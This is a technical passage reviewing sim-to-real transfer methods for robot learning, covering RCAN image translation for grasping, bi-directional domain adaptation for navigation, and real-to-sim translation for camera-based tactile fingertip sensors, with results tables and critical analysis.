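The basic scheme of real-to-sim translation gives the policy only G's output. RCAN's policy also receives the real image, so translation does not fully shield it from the visual gap. During simulation training, the randomised image takes the place of the real one. The policy can extract information more easily from the translated image, but nothing prevents it from using the randomised image too. James and colleagues did not report a test with the translated image alone, so their results do not show how well the basic scheme would have worked. The patent covers both versions.

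The policy also trains on the translator's outputs rather than on images directly from the canonical simulator. It can therefore adapt to some of the translator's errors, as could the position detector that Inoue and colleagues trained on blurry autoencoder images. But RCAN gives up two of the practical advantages that Zhang and colleagues described, because the translator must be ready before policy training starts and must process the training images.

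### Results without real training data

James and colleagues tested each policy on several real Kuka arms. Each arm had its own set of five or six objects, none of which had appeared in training, and made 102 grasp attempts. An attempt failed if the arm had not grasped anything after 20 time steps. After a successful grasp, the arm dropped the object back into the tray at a random place.

The table compares RCAN with policies trained directly on three levels of domain randomisation. The mild level varied the textures and colours of the tray, objects and arm, changed the light, and used six backgrounds showing the real camera's view. The medium level added varied images on the floor. The heavy level was the randomisation used to train RCAN's translator. The last two columns give success on the real arms after further training on real grasps.

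| Training | In simulation | Real arms, no further training | After 5,000 real grasps | After 28,000 real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 real grasps | – | 87% | 85% | 96% |
| Canonical simulator only | 99% | 21% | 30% | – |
| Mild randomisation | 98% | 37% | 85% | – |
| Medium randomisation | 98% | 35% | 77% | – |
| Heavy randomisation | 98% | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% | 94% |

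The policy trained in the canonical simulator succeeded on 99% of grasps in that simulator but 21% on the real arms. Domain randomisation raised success on the real arms to between 33% and 37%, and RCAN raised it to 70%.

The number of arms is not stated, but a later Google study with the same kind of arm and the same 102 attempts per arm used four. With four arms, each percentage would come from 408 attempts and have a margin of error of at most about five points. Chance could then explain the differences between the three levels of randomisation, but not RCAN's lead. Each figure also appears to come from one trained policy tested on perhaps two dozen objects, which is a larger source of doubt.

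The comparison with heavy randomisation is the most informative because both methods used the same random textures and lights, so RCAN's advantage cannot have come from training on more variety. James and colleagues had expected that heavy randomisation might make reinforcement learning unstable, as it had with other algorithms, but QT-Opt trained well and reached 98% in simulation. The randomised policies learned to grasp under all the variation the simulator offered, yet still failed on most real attempts.

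James and colleagues suggest that RCAN does better because the translator handles the visual complexity and leaves the policy with a simpler problem. This is plausible, but RCAN also had the advantage of a translator trained on masks, depth images and canonical pictures, while the randomised policies learned only from rewards. Training a randomised policy to predict masks and depth as well would make the comparison fairer, and might show a smaller difference.

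Domain randomisation is not always this weak. When Huang and colleagues removed the clutter from their tabletop tests in 2026, domain randomisation raised success from 48% to 70%.

RCAN's own 29-point drop between simulation and reality has several possible causes, which the experiment did not separate. One is the dynamics gap, since translating images cannot correct errors in simulated friction or contact. Another is the translator, which reproduced the gripper noticeably less well from real images than from randomised ones, so a real image was not quite equivalent to another randomised simulator image. Zhang and colleagues had raised this objection to domain randomisation, and it also applies to a translator trained by randomisation.

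### What 5,000 real grasps changed

James and colleagues then continued training each policy on real grasps. The robots collected 5,000 in a day, practising on about 1,000 varied objects, none of which were test objects. For RCAN, they also kept training on new simulated data, and they updated the policy but not the translator. This is no longer zero-shot transfer, because it involves the retraining that real-to-sim translation is meant to avoid.

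RCAN's success rate rose from 70% to 91% after 5,000 real grasps. The randomised policies improved much more, from 33–37% to 77–85%. RCAN's lead over heavy randomisation shrank from 37 points with no real grasps to 6 points after 5,000 and 2 points after 28,000. James and colleagues tested only RCAN and the mildly randomised policy along the way, and both made most of their improvement in the first 2,000 grasps.

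A mildly randomised policy with no translator reached 85% grasp success after a day of practice on the real robot, well above RCAN's 70% without practice, so translation is worth most when the policy cannot practise on the real robot at all. Grasping is unusually well suited to practice because the robot can check its own success by dropping the object and comparing pictures of the tray. If a person had to judge every attempt or reset the scene, 5,000 attempts would take far more human work.

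The policy trained only in the canonical simulator reached 30% after the same practice, so simulation training alone does not explain the fast improvement. James and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation forces a network to learn general visual features that adapt easily to a new environment.

RCAN and the policy trained on 580,000 real grasps are better compared after each has practised with 28,000 grasps of its own, because these expose a policy's particular mistakes. At that point RCAN reached 94% and the other policy 96%, though RCAN had used only about 5% as many real grasps in total. The paper also emphasises an earlier result, in which RCAN's 91% exceeded the other policy's 87% with less than 1% as much real data, but the other policy had not yet practised with its own grasps.

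### Mistaking artefacts for objects

If the gripper closed on nothing or an object slipped out, the original QT-Opt policy opened the gripper and tried again. The policy learned this regrasping, which Kalashnikov and colleagues had not programmed, because the reward depended on the whole attempt.

With RCAN, the robot seldom regrasped. The translator sometimes left small artefacts near the gripper, and since many of the objects were also small, the policy could not easily distinguish an artefact from a held object. Its other inputs gave the gripper's height and whether it was open or closed, but not whether there was anything between the fingers. The robot mostly kept its other corrective behaviour, such as pushing objects into a better position. James and colleagues did not count how many attempts failed because the robot did not regrasp.

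Such errors can persist because the training losses penalise them very little. The camera image is 472 by 472 pixels, so an artefact 20 pixels wide and 20 high covers less than 0.2% of it. Removing the artefact would barely reduce the average pixel error, yet its presence can determine whether the robot lifts an empty gripper or tries again. The discriminator also does little to prevent the error, since a gripper holding a small object is a normal canonical image.

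The policy started regrasping again after the 5,000 real grasps. The translator had not changed, so the policy must have changed how it used its inputs. James and colleagues think it learned to get information about some parts of the scene from the original camera image. If so, it recovered regrasping partly by bypassing the translator. They expect that with enough real practice the policy would eventually ignore the translated image.

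### A translator trained with the policy's estimates

Rao, Harris and colleagues addressed task-relevant errors of this kind in *RL-CycleGAN* (2020), though they translated in the opposite direction. Their CycleGAN made simulated grasping pictures look real during policy training, and the finished policy received camera images directly. They added a loss that penalises any change in the policy's Q-values:

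L_scene = the sum of (q_i − q_j)² over all pairs of versions of the same picture

The versions are the original image, its translation, and that translation converted back, and each q is the estimated value of the same action. This loss term, which RCAN lacks, penalizes the translator for changing that value. If the translator deletes the object under the gripper, the value of closing the gripper falls and the loss rises, even if the object covers only a few pixels.

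Policies trained only on translated simulator images had a 61% success rate on real Kuka arms with plain CycleGAN and 70% with RL-CycleGAN. RCAN also reached 70%, but it used no real images, whereas Rao and colleagues trained the RL-CycleGAN translator on images from 580,000 real grasps. When the policies also practised on real robots, RL-CycleGAN reached 94% with 15,000 real grasps in total, while RCAN needed 28,000 to match that.

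Rao and colleagues also pointed out two drawbacks of RCAN. Someone has to design the canonical scene and the randomisation for each task, and the robot has to run the translator on every frame, which can be impractical if the translator is much larger than the policy. The original QT-Opt policy had only about 1.2 million weights.

### Other plain forms

James later helped adapt RCAN to off-road driving in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (Xie and colleagues, 2022). Because outdoor scenery is much less controlled than a tray, they replaced the canonical picture with a map that assigns each pixel to one of six classes, such as ground, rocks or trees. They trained the translator on randomised simulator images, as in RCAN, but their policy received only the map, the vehicle's recent path and its goal, and no longer the original camera image.

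They tested it mainly on recorded drives from two locations in California, measuring the distance between the end of the policy's planned path and the point the human driver had reached about three seconds later. The normalised error was 0.29 at the first location and 0.38 at the second, compared with 0.45 and 0.50 for a policy trained directly on randomised images. A version that produced coloured pictures, as RCAN does, had an error of 0.38 at the first location, so the choice of canonical form seems to matter. Removing the depth loss raised the error there from 0.29 to 0.33, but results varied by a similar amount between training runs, so this is weak support for that part of RCAN's design.

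Recorded drives do not test closed-loop driving. The team also ran the system on a real off-road vehicle, which steered around a rock, but they reported no success rate. The translator could label shadows as new objects, and the policy would then respond to something that was not there, as with the artefacts near RCAN's gripper.

In *Randomized-to-Canonical Model Predictive Control for Real-world Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Yamanokuchi, Kwon and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a controller that plans by predicting what will happen next. They trained the prediction model on randomised images, and a real robot hand then turned a valve without any training on real data.

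*Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (2025) describes a system that produces a plain scene without a specially trained translator. It uses general-purpose segmentation models to cut the gripper and the relevant objects out of each camera frame, then places them on a black background or a coloured grid. If the segmentation misses an object, the policy receives an image without it.

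## Indoor navigation when both the images and the motion differ

The grasping experiment could not show how much of RCAN's 29-point drop came from the images and how much from the motion. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set up an experiment in which they could switch the image and motion differences on and off separately. In their method, Bi-directional Domain Adaptation (BDA), one network translates the robot's images at deployment, and another corrects the simulator's motion while the policy is training.

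### Two corrections in opposite directions

The translator is a standard CycleGAN, without the semantic and shift losses of VR-Goggles. It converts both colour and depth images. It learns from unpaired images, which the robot collects while driving under a policy already trained in simulation.

The same drives supply the data for the motion-correction network. The system records how each action changes the robot's position (x, y) and heading θ. From the state before the action and the action itself, the network learns to predict that change. Its loss is a weighted squared error:

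L = average of [ 2(Δx − Δx̂)² + 2(Δy − Δŷ)² + (Δθ − Δθ̂)² ]

The hats mark the network's predictions. Position counts twice as much as heading because a run's success depends on where the robot stops. Squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average result of an action, so the network does not learn from this loss how widely the results vary.

The trained network then becomes part of the simulator. Each step of further training goes like this:

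1. The policy chooses an action, such as driving forward 25 cm.
2. The simulator computes where the robot should end up.
3. The network predicts where the real robot would end up, perhaps a few centimetres short and slightly turned.
4. The program moves the simulated robot there and renders the next image from that position.

The policy has already trained for 100 million steps in the ordinary simulator, and this second round adapts it to the real robot's motion. At deployment, only the translator and the policy run.

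Truong and colleagues correct the motion in the simulator because a program can put a simulated robot in any state, while a real robot that stops 3 cm short after a wheel slips has to continue from there. Images can be translated at deployment because software can alter a picture after the camera has taken it. This also keeps sensing separate from acting, so a new camera requires only a new translator. New motors, however, require more policy training, so BDA gives up part of the convenience of leaving the policy unchanged.

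Engineers can also correct motion at deployment by changing the commands. If a robot always drives 10% short, software can command a slightly longer distance. *ASAP* (2025), which studies agile movement in humanoid robots, considers such corrections without further policy training, but reports that fine-tuning the policy in a corrected simulator works better.

Learned motion corrections generally assume that whatever the sensors do not measure can be inferred from the robot's recent history, according to *World Translation* (2026). The BDA network, however, receives only the current state and action, so it cannot distinguish a full battery from a nearly empty one, even if the robot moves differently with each.

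### A noisy simulator in place of a real robot

COVID-19 restrictions prevented tests on a real robot, so Truong and colleagues used a noisier copy of the Habitat simulator in place of the real world. They trained the policy without noise in 72 scanned buildings and tested it in a scanned laboratory, 6.5 by 10 metres, that was not used in training.

The experiments used three noise settings. Each combined one kind of random grain in the colour image (Gaussian, speckle or Poisson), one level of simulated depth-camera error, and one kind of motion noise. The motion noise came from measurements of a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot, under three controllers. In each setting, the policy was tested with no noise, with sensor noise only, with motion noise only, and with both.

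The robot receives the coordinates of its goal at the start of a run, and its own exact position and heading throughout. It can drive forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 20 cm of the goal after at most 200 steps and 40 collisions. The team turned off sliding along walls, following *Sim2Real Predictivity*.

Each result comes from 150 runs, with five routes in each of three obstacle layouts and ten runs per route. Because there are only 15 different routes, a single difficult one can lower the success rate by almost seven percentage points.

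Success rates ignore detours. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of runs. S_i is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p_i is the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it always arrives but drives twice as far as necessary, or if it takes the shortest path but arrives only half the time.

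### What each part repaired

Each cell in the table gives the success rates in per cent for the Gaussian, speckle and Poisson settings, in that order. The last column is for a policy fine-tuned in the noisy simulator for a million steps, far more than anyone could collect on a real robot.

| Noise in the test | Original policy | Translator only | Motion correction only | Both parts | Fine-tuned directly |
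|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 98, 100 | 80, 85, 100 | 99, 97, 100 |
| Sensor only | 10, 11, 7 | 100, 100, 68 | 21, 3, 25 | 97, 70, 96 | 99, 99, 100 |
| Motion only | 89, 71, 93 | 86, 79, 95 | 100, 100, 100 | 99, 97, 100 | 100, 100, 99 |
| Both | 32, 8, 14 | 78, 68, 63 | 16, 3, 25 | 100, 99, 99 | 100, 100, 100 |

Sensor noise hurt performance far more than motion noise did. The original policy still reached most goals when its movements were inaccurate, but hardly any when its images were grainy. The task was still possible with grainy images, since the directly fine-tuned policies could handle them. Policies trained from scratch with both kinds of noise failed on clean images. Both failures happened because the images were unfamiliar, which is the problem a translator can solve.

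With only sensor noise, the translator raised the success rate from 10% to 100% in the Gaussian setting and from 11% to 100% in the speckle setting. It was less successful in the Poisson setting, which also had the largest depth errors.

With motion noise only, the translator had no consistent effect. Success fell from 89% to 86% in one setting and rose by eight and two points in the other two. Average SPL rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. Motion correction raised average SPL to 0.66 and success to 100% in all three settings. The directly fine-tuned policy had a similar SPL of 0.65, so most of the remaining inefficiency is probably unavoidable for a robot that keeps drifting off course.

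When both kinds of noise were present, the translator alone reached 63% to 78%, motion correction alone reached 3% to 25%, and the two together reached 99% to 100%. Motion correction alone was on average no better than the original policy. It added 22 to 36 points only once the policy received usable images, so an engineer who tried it first could easily have concluded that motion didn't matter.

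The parts overlap somewhat. In the Poisson setting with sensor noise only, adding motion correction to the translator raised success from 68% to 96%, although there was no motion error to correct. The team had fine-tuned that policy for the test with both kinds of noise, and the extra training with imperfect movements probably also made it more tolerant of the translator's mistakes. The comparison does not include a policy given the same amount of extra training in the uncorrected simulator, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the correction itself.

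### When the full system did worse

In the speckle setting with only sensor noise, the full system had a 70% success rate, while the translator alone had 100%. With no noise, the full system's success rate was 80% and 85% in two of the three settings, compared with 100% for the original policy.

Truong and colleagues attribute this to robots getting stuck. With sliding turned off, a robot that touches an obstacle can repeat the same useless move until the run ends. Motion noise shifts it a little each time, which can free it. Adding motion noise to the Gaussian sensor noise raised the original policy's success from 10% to 32%, which fits this explanation well. *Out of the Box* (2021) reports that real LoCoBots trained with sliding on get stuck too.

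But this explanation is incomplete, because the policy with motion correction alone also had no motion noise to free it in these tests, yet it reached 98% to 100% success. Only the combination with the translator failed. Chance may have played a part, since failing on three of the 15 routes would reduce success to 80%.

Whatever the cause, correcting a gap that doesn't exist can do harm, so it is worth running the diagnostic tests in *Physical AI* first.

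### How much real data the method saves

BDA's main advantage over direct fine-tuning is that it needs far less data from the target environment. In one setting, BDA with 5,000 samples matched the SPL of a policy fine-tuned on about 585,000, or 117 times as many. A sample is one action with the state before and after it. Truong and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that a real robot takes about six minutes to collect 70 samples, so 5,000 would take about 7 hours and 585,000 about 836 hours.

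The savings in the other two settings were 36-fold and 32-fold, so the 61-fold average depends heavily on one result. Even a 32-fold saving would cut months of robot time to days. Most of BDA's improvement came from its first 1,000 samples.

BDA needs fewer samples than direct fine-tuning because it uses its 5,000 samples to train two fairly simple models, after which the policy can practise in the corrected simulator for as long as necessary. Direct fine-tuning has to teach the policy about the new images and the new motion through rewards alone. With a million samples, fine-tuning did slightly better than BDA in two of the settings with both kinds of noise, and clearly better in the third, where its SPL was 0.73 against BDA's 0.63. The data saving is also measured only against fine-tuning, which needs many samples. Domain randomisation needs none from the target environment, but the experiments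 did not test it.

### Evidence from real images and real robots

The sensor noise reproduces only part of the visual gap between simulation and reality. Both copies of the simulator render the same room scan, so the translator mostly had to remove grain and smooth the depth image. Real images also differ from simulated ones in lighting, reflections and materials.

Truong and colleagues checked the translator using real images of the laboratory from before the pandemic. They calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a recognition network extracts from two image collections. Lower scores mean greater similarity. Translation reduced the distance between real and simulated images from 100.74 to 83.05, and the distance between simulated images with Gaussian noise and clean ones from 98.73 to 88.44.

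This evidence is encouraging but limited. The score compares whole collections of images, so it cannot show whether a particular translated image still has the obstacle in the right place. It is also a poor measure of what the policy needs, since in the Gaussian setting success rose from 10% to 100% while most of the distance remained. The real images were smaller than those in the main experiments, and no policy used the translated images to drive a real robot.

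The simulated motion noise may also be unrealistic. When the team trained a motion-correction network on recordings of a real LoCoBot in the laboratory, the average forward error was about twice that in the noise model, but the average heading error during turns was about a tenth of the model's, at 0.004 radians instead of 0.043. *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an earlier study with the same type of robot, found that simulated tests predicted real results best with this motion noise switched off. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much a real LoCoBot gains from motion correction.

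*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Navigation* (Li, Chaplot and colleagues, 2020) tested image translation on a real LoCoBot. The study trained the translator with an added loss that keeps the policy's internal features stable when an image's style changes. It left the policy fixed and did not correct the motion. The robot reached its goal in 3 of 18 trials with untranslated images and 14 of 18 with translated ones. The four failures with translated images all occurred in a kitchen that was absent from the translator's training images, while the robot succeeded in all nine trials in corridors that were included. This weakly suggests that the remaining problem was the images rather than the motion, but there were few trials.

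In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) studied the motion gap on Spot, a commercial four-legged robot. They trained policies that used depth images without a translator and commanded the robot's speed, leaving the legs to the manufacturer's controller. These policies succeeded in all 15 real runs even with no model of motion errors, and adding random errors based on 6,000 real measurements raised SPL from 0.83 to 0.89. Policies trained with a detailed simulation of the legs succeeded in only 40% to 67% of runs, partly because the slower simulator limited how much training they got. For navigation, a good built-in controller can therefore remove much of the dynamics gap without a learned correction.

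*QuadVerse* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repeating the two-part comparison on hardware, although both of its corrections act during training. A four-legged robot had to walk to a coloured cone outdoors, using a policy trained in a photorealistic reconstruction of the site with a learned correction for its motors. It succeeded in 84% of 25 trials. Success fell to 36% without the reconstruction and to 76% without the motor correction. The reconstruction also supplies the shape of the ground, so the larger drop is not purely visual. The smaller drop is two trials and could be luck, but without the motor correction the average time to reach the cone also rose from 14.2 to 18.2 seconds, as the robot strayed from its commanded path.

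## Robot touch: cameras inside fingertips, from 2021 to 2026

Some touch sensors contain a camera that films only the inside of a soft fingertip, whereas a navigation robot's translator has to handle whatever passes in front of the camera. When the fingertip presses on something, the camera records how its skin deforms. The TacTip, from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, has small pins on the inside of its skin, and the camera records the movement of their marked tips. In GelSight-type sensors such as the DIGIT, a dent in a soft gel changes the shading of the image.

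The fingertip's closed housing suits real-to-sim translation because it keeps out daylight, shadows and background clutter. In *Tactile Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Real-to-Sim Image Translation*, Church, Hadsell and colleagues (2021) trained a translator on paired images, as was done with RCAN for grasping. They did not need RCAN's random textures and lights because the camera always films the same markers on the same plain background.

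Paired images are also much easier to make for touch than for a room. A robot arm presses the fingertip onto a 3D-printed part at a chosen position, angle and depth, and the simulator repeats the press. The simulated scene needs only that part, and the file used to print it already gives its exact shape.

### A simulator that computes only depth

Soft skin is slow to simulate. Church and colleagues cite a soft-body simulation of another sensor in which each reading took up to 5 seconds, far too slow for reinforcement learning. They simulated a rigid fingertip and let objects pass a few millimetres into it. A virtual camera inside the fingertip measures the distance to each surface, and the program subtracts this from the distance when nothing is touching to find how far the object has pushed in at each pixel. One graphics card could render up to 1,000 of these depth images per second.

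This translator converts the real camera's picture of markers into a depth image. The two look nothing alike, so it has to infer the depth of the contact from the positions of the markers rather than just change the image's style. The policy never receives the pictures of markers.

The translator was a pix2pix network, with one version for edges, one for flat surfaces and one for small balls. Each was trained on 5,000 image pairs and checked on 2,000 more. Collecting each version's images took about 5 hours on the robot and 100 seconds in simulation. The simulated images had an artificial border, and at first the network produced a realistic border but a poorer imprint. The team therefore removed the border during training and pasted it back on after translation.

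Translations of images held back from training scored above 0.99 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. High scores are easy to reach, though, because most of each depth image is empty.

### Why the translator ignores sideways stretch

When a fingertip slides along an edge, friction drags its skin sideways. This stretch, called shear, depends on the fingertip's recent motion and moves the markers even if the depth of contact stays the same. A translator trained only on straight presses could turn an image with shifted markers into a simulator image of a different contact.

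Church and colleagues therefore slid the sensor by a random amount before taking each real training picture. The paired simulated image showed only the depth at the final position, with no shear. Real images with different amounts of stretch in the skin thus had the same correct output, so the translator could reduce its loss only by ignoring the stretch. The team skipped the random slide for the rolling task, because a rolling ball hardly drags the skin.

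The missing shear also explains why they translated from real to simulated images. In the other direction, a single depth image corresponds to many real ones with different amounts of shear, so there is no one correct output. In *SimShear* (Freud, Lin and Lepora, 2025), an ordinary pix2pix network that turned simulated touch images into real ones reached a structural similarity of only 0.17. Giving the network the amount and direction of shear as well raised the score to 0.65.

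Ignoring shear means the policy learns where the object touches the skin and how deeply, but not about sideways forces. Location and depth are enough to trace an edge, but a robot holding a heavy object may need to feel it pulling on the skin.

### Four tasks out of five

Church and colleagues trained five policies in simulation and transferred four of them to a real arm without further training.

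| Task | Measure | Real arm | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an edge | Average distance from the edge, for four shapes | 1.1–1.6 mm | 0.5–1.4 mm |
| Following a curved surface | Average error in contact depth | 0.57 mm | 0.30 mm |
| Rolling a ball to a goal | Successful trials | 100 of 100 | Similar paths, with less noise |
| Pushing an object along a path | Average distance from the path, for nine combinations of object and path | 9.9–16.7 mm | 10.1–24.1 mm |
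| Balancing a pole | – | Not transferred | Learned |

The edge-following policy and its translator were trained only on straight edges, yet the arm also followed curves and sharp corners. It swung from side to side, as it did in simulation, but the swings were larger on the real arm, where more time passed between taking an image and acting on it. That delay is part of the dynamics gap, and a better translator would not shorten it.

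For the rolling task, the arm moved each of four ball bearings to 25 goals in a row without a failure. The smallest was 2 mm across, while the simulated balls were at least 5 mm. A trial counted as a success if the ball came within about 2 mm of the goal. The sensor hid the ball, so the team judged its position from the touch image, and the result has no independent check.

Pushing was the least accurate task, but image translation was probably not the main cause. The error averaged over the nine combinations was 12.7 mm on the real arm and 14.2 mm in simulation, where no images were translated. Small errors built up until the object veered off the path. Church and colleagues blame the simulator's rough model of the soft tip, the object and friction.

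The balancing policy learned its task only with physical settings that the team's UR5 arm could not achieve, so its failure to transfer is not evidence of how well the translator works.

### Light touches and hard squeezes

The same laboratory soon tried the method on other sensors. In *Tactile Gym 2.0*, Lin, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) used it with a more compact TacTip, a DIGIT, and a hybrid with TacTip skin on a DIGIT housing. They also replaced the arm, which cost about $45,000, with a $2,700 one. Edge-following errors stayed between 0.6 and 1.8 mm.

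With the DIGIT, the robot pushed a cube and a cylinder along all three test paths but could not push a triangular prism along any of them. The prism was the lightest object, at 185 g, and the DIGIT's gel is fairly stiff, so the contact hardly dented it. The translator had trained on presses at least 1 mm deep. When the team added 50 g to the prism, the same policy and translator completed all three paths, with errors of about 18 mm. Lin and colleagues think the extra weight brought the touch images back within the range of the translator's training data.

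The simulated skin can respond wrongly even when the translator works well. In *Bi-Touch*, Lin, Church and colleagues (2023) trained two arms to turn an object held between their fingertips. On the real arms, the policy squeezed the object, which could have broken the sensors, because it had learned in simulation that squeezing turned the object faster. The team changed the reward and the training goals, but making the simulated skin stiffer and less damped helped most, because the touch image then responded more strongly to depth. They had to retrain the policy because the error was in the simulated physics.

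Depth is still a common choice of signal. In *Tacmap*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2026) translate touch images from a robot hand's curved fingertips into depth maps. In their tests, the simulated and real maps differed in depth by a median of 15% for a cylinder and 19% for a square block. They report that a policy trained in simulation then rotated a ball in the real hand, but give no success rate. They name the lack of shear as a limitation, because a hand needs shear to sense that an object is about to slip.

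### Putting the shear back

Researchers have restored shear in several ways. *HydroShear*, by Dang, Lee and colleagues, simulates the physics, including when a sticking contact begins to slip. Freud and colleagues add shear to the simulated images during training. Their network produces a realistic touch image from a depth image and the contact's sideways movement and rotation, which a rigid-body simulator can easily supply. The controller then works on raw sensor images at deployment, without a translator.

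Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *TactileLab*, kept the translator and added a second simulated signal, which they call simulated tactile flow. It is a picture in which every pixel in contact has a small arrow, showing how the object's surface is moving across the fingertip:

F(p) = Π(x_{t+Δt}) − Π(x_t)

Here p is a pixel, x_t is the point of the object that presses into the skin at that pixel, and x_{t+Δt} is the same point one time step later. Both positions are relative to the sensor, and Π projects them onto the image. The flow is zero outside the contact. If a flat object slides to the right, the depth image may not change, but every flow arrow inside the contact points right. If the object twists, the arrows form a circle. The simulator already tracks how the object and the fingertip move, so it can compute the flow without simulating soft skin.

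At deployment, one translator produces the depth image from a single camera frame, as before. Another produces the flow from two consecutive frames, since it has to detect movement. The flow translator has a discriminator, as in pix2pix, and a loss that counts only the pixels in contact:

L_flow = average of ‖C ⊙ (F − F̂)‖₁ / (‖C‖₁ + δ)

C is 1 where there is contact and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, F is the simulated flow and F̂ is the translator's output. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the contact area stops the empty part of the image from diluting the error.

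To collect training pairs, a robot presses the sensor onto an object and records an image. It then slides, tilts or twists the sensor without breaking contact and records another. The simulator computes the flow for the same movement. The new translator learns to measure this sideways motion, which the 2021 translator was trained to ignore.

### Six sensors

Lin and colleagues tested the flow translator on six sensors, three with markers and three without. They trained a separate network on simulated flow to estimate how fast the object was moving and turning, then gave it flow translated from real images. At a press depth of 1 mm, the network's average error in sideways speed was 0.24 to 0.48 mm per second, compared with about 0.30 on simulated flow. For turning, the error was 1.0 to 1.3 degrees per second on four sensors, 2.2 on a domed TacTip and 3.3 on the DIGIT. Pressing the domed TacTip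 5 mm deep reduced its turning error to 1.25.

On a GelSight Mini without markers, a network that estimated sideways speed directly from the images did no better than always guessing the average, with an error of 1.79 mm per second. With translated flow, the error was 0.34 mm per second. The translator used the same kind of images, so they must have contained the information needed. The direct network probably did worse because it trained on only three numbers per pair of images, while the translator trained on a correct answer for every pixel in contact.

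The paper's discussion still cites this sensor's poor performance as a warning that the camera must be able to see sideways deformation. That warning fits the direct estimates but not the translated ones.

### Following an object with two arms

In the first real task, one arm moves an object and a second arm has to keep its fingertip in the same place on it. Depth alone tracks this motion poorly, because the imprint of a flat surface barely changes as the surface moves sideways. In simulation, a policy with flow followed the object better than one with depth, and adding depth to flow made little difference to the final result.

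The policy had trained only on a rigid cube moving in straight lines. On the real arms, the average position error with a cube was 0.9 mm on straight paths and 1.4 mm on circles. It rose to 1.8 and 2.9 mm with a soft ball, and to 4.2 and 6.4 mm with a foam model of a brain, which has an irregular surface and deforms under pressure.

Lin and colleagues did not run a depth-only policy on the real arms, so the evidence that this task needs flow comes from simulation. Freud and colleagues' controller did similar tasks without translation at deployment, and kept errors to 1–2 mm even when its two arms lifted a soft toy brain together. But its arms had only four axes, while the TactileLab policy controlled position and rotation in all directions.

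### Turning objects in the hand

The harder task was to rotate an object held by the fingers of a LEAP Hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints. In the first stage of training, a policy learned with information available only in the simulator, such as the object's mass, friction and exact position. In the second, the policy stayed fixed while another network learned to infer a summary of that information from the joints, recent actions and touch images.

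The simulated objects were all capsules, which have no edges. The team tested the real hand on two cylindrical objects, four round ones and four boxes or box-like containers, for up to 30 seconds at a time. The table gives the average number of full turns.

| What the policy received | All objects | Cylinders | Round objects | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and past actions | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.45 |
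| The same, plus contact point and force | 1.61 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 0.28 |
| The same as the first row, plus depth images | 1.70 | 2.18 | 2.24 | 1.04 |
| The same as the first row, plus depth and flow | 1.95 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 1.33 |

Depth images made the clearest difference on boxes. A contact point and a force carry little information about a touch, and near an edge or corner they took values that had not occurred with capsules, so the fingers jammed or the hand dropped the box. A depth image shows the edge itself, and both policies with depth images lasted the full 30 seconds in every trial.

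The benefit of flow is less certain. It added a quarter of a turn on average, which could be luck, because the standard deviation between trials was about 0.8 turns, and a full turn for boxes. The contact-point policy's overall figure of 1.61 turns is also hard to reconcile with its results by shape, which average about 1.2 turns when weighted by the number of objects of each shape. The same calculation comes within 0.05 turns of the other three overall figures. Depth images may therefore have a larger advantage over contact points than the first column shows.

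The evidence for the combined signal is somewhat stronger in simulation. When the object was randomly pushed and twisted, the hand dropped it in 48% of runs with joint positions alone, 21% with contact points and 12% with depth and flow. *OpenTac* (2026) also found a benefit from shear, on a different kind of sensor. Policies that sensed shear inserted pegs and plugs more reliably than policies that sensed only pressure.

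Flow also has a weakness, because Lin and colleagues assume that the skin sticks to the object. The simulated arrows follow the object's motion, but the real camera records only the skin. If the object slips without dragging the skin along, the translator receives little motion as input, and the policy may not detect that the hand is losing its grip. The team warns that a sudden disturbance could put the hand in a state from which it cannot recover.

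### An idealised sensor and unpaired touches

Church's depth images leave out something that the real sensor measures. Yang, Wi and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *Tactile Sim2Real without Tactile Simulation via Bottlenecked Latent Reconstruction*, training their policy on a signal richer than any real sensor can provide. The signal, which they call an oracle sensor, consists of point clouds showing the complete shapes and positions of the fingertips and the object, together with the force on each fingertip. A simulator can supply all of it without a model of any particular touch sensor.

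They also avoided having to reproduce each press exactly. They fixed the object in a known place and let the robot grip it at random positions and shift its grip slightly, on the real robot and separately in simulation. A program then matched each real touch to the simulated ones with the smallest distance

D = ‖q_t^sim − q_t^real‖ + λ ‖q_{t−1}^sim − q_{t−1}^real‖

where q is the robot's measured position, t is the time step and λ is a weight below 1. Since the object is in the same place in both worlds, similar robot positions mean similar contacts. Even the force leaves a trace, because a harder grip squashes the soft skin and brings the fingertip closer to the object. The earlier position helps to capture shear. For each combination of task and sensor, the real robot needed about 40 minutes to collect the data, with nobody attending it.

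The translator converts a compressed code for the real touch image into a code for the oracle's reading. Several oracle readings may fit the same touch image, and an ordinary network would tend to average them. The translator instead starts from random noise and generates one plausible reading.

A translator cannot recover a force that the sensor did not register, but a policy trained on exact forces may depend on it. Yang and colleagues therefore added a short second stage of training in simulation, with 13% as many steps as the first. At each step, the program converts the oracle's reading into the real sensor's code and back, which removes whatever that sensor could not have measured, and the policy learns to act on what remains. This stage changes the policy's weights, so the full method goes beyond basic real-to-sim translation, but the team also tested a version without the second stage.

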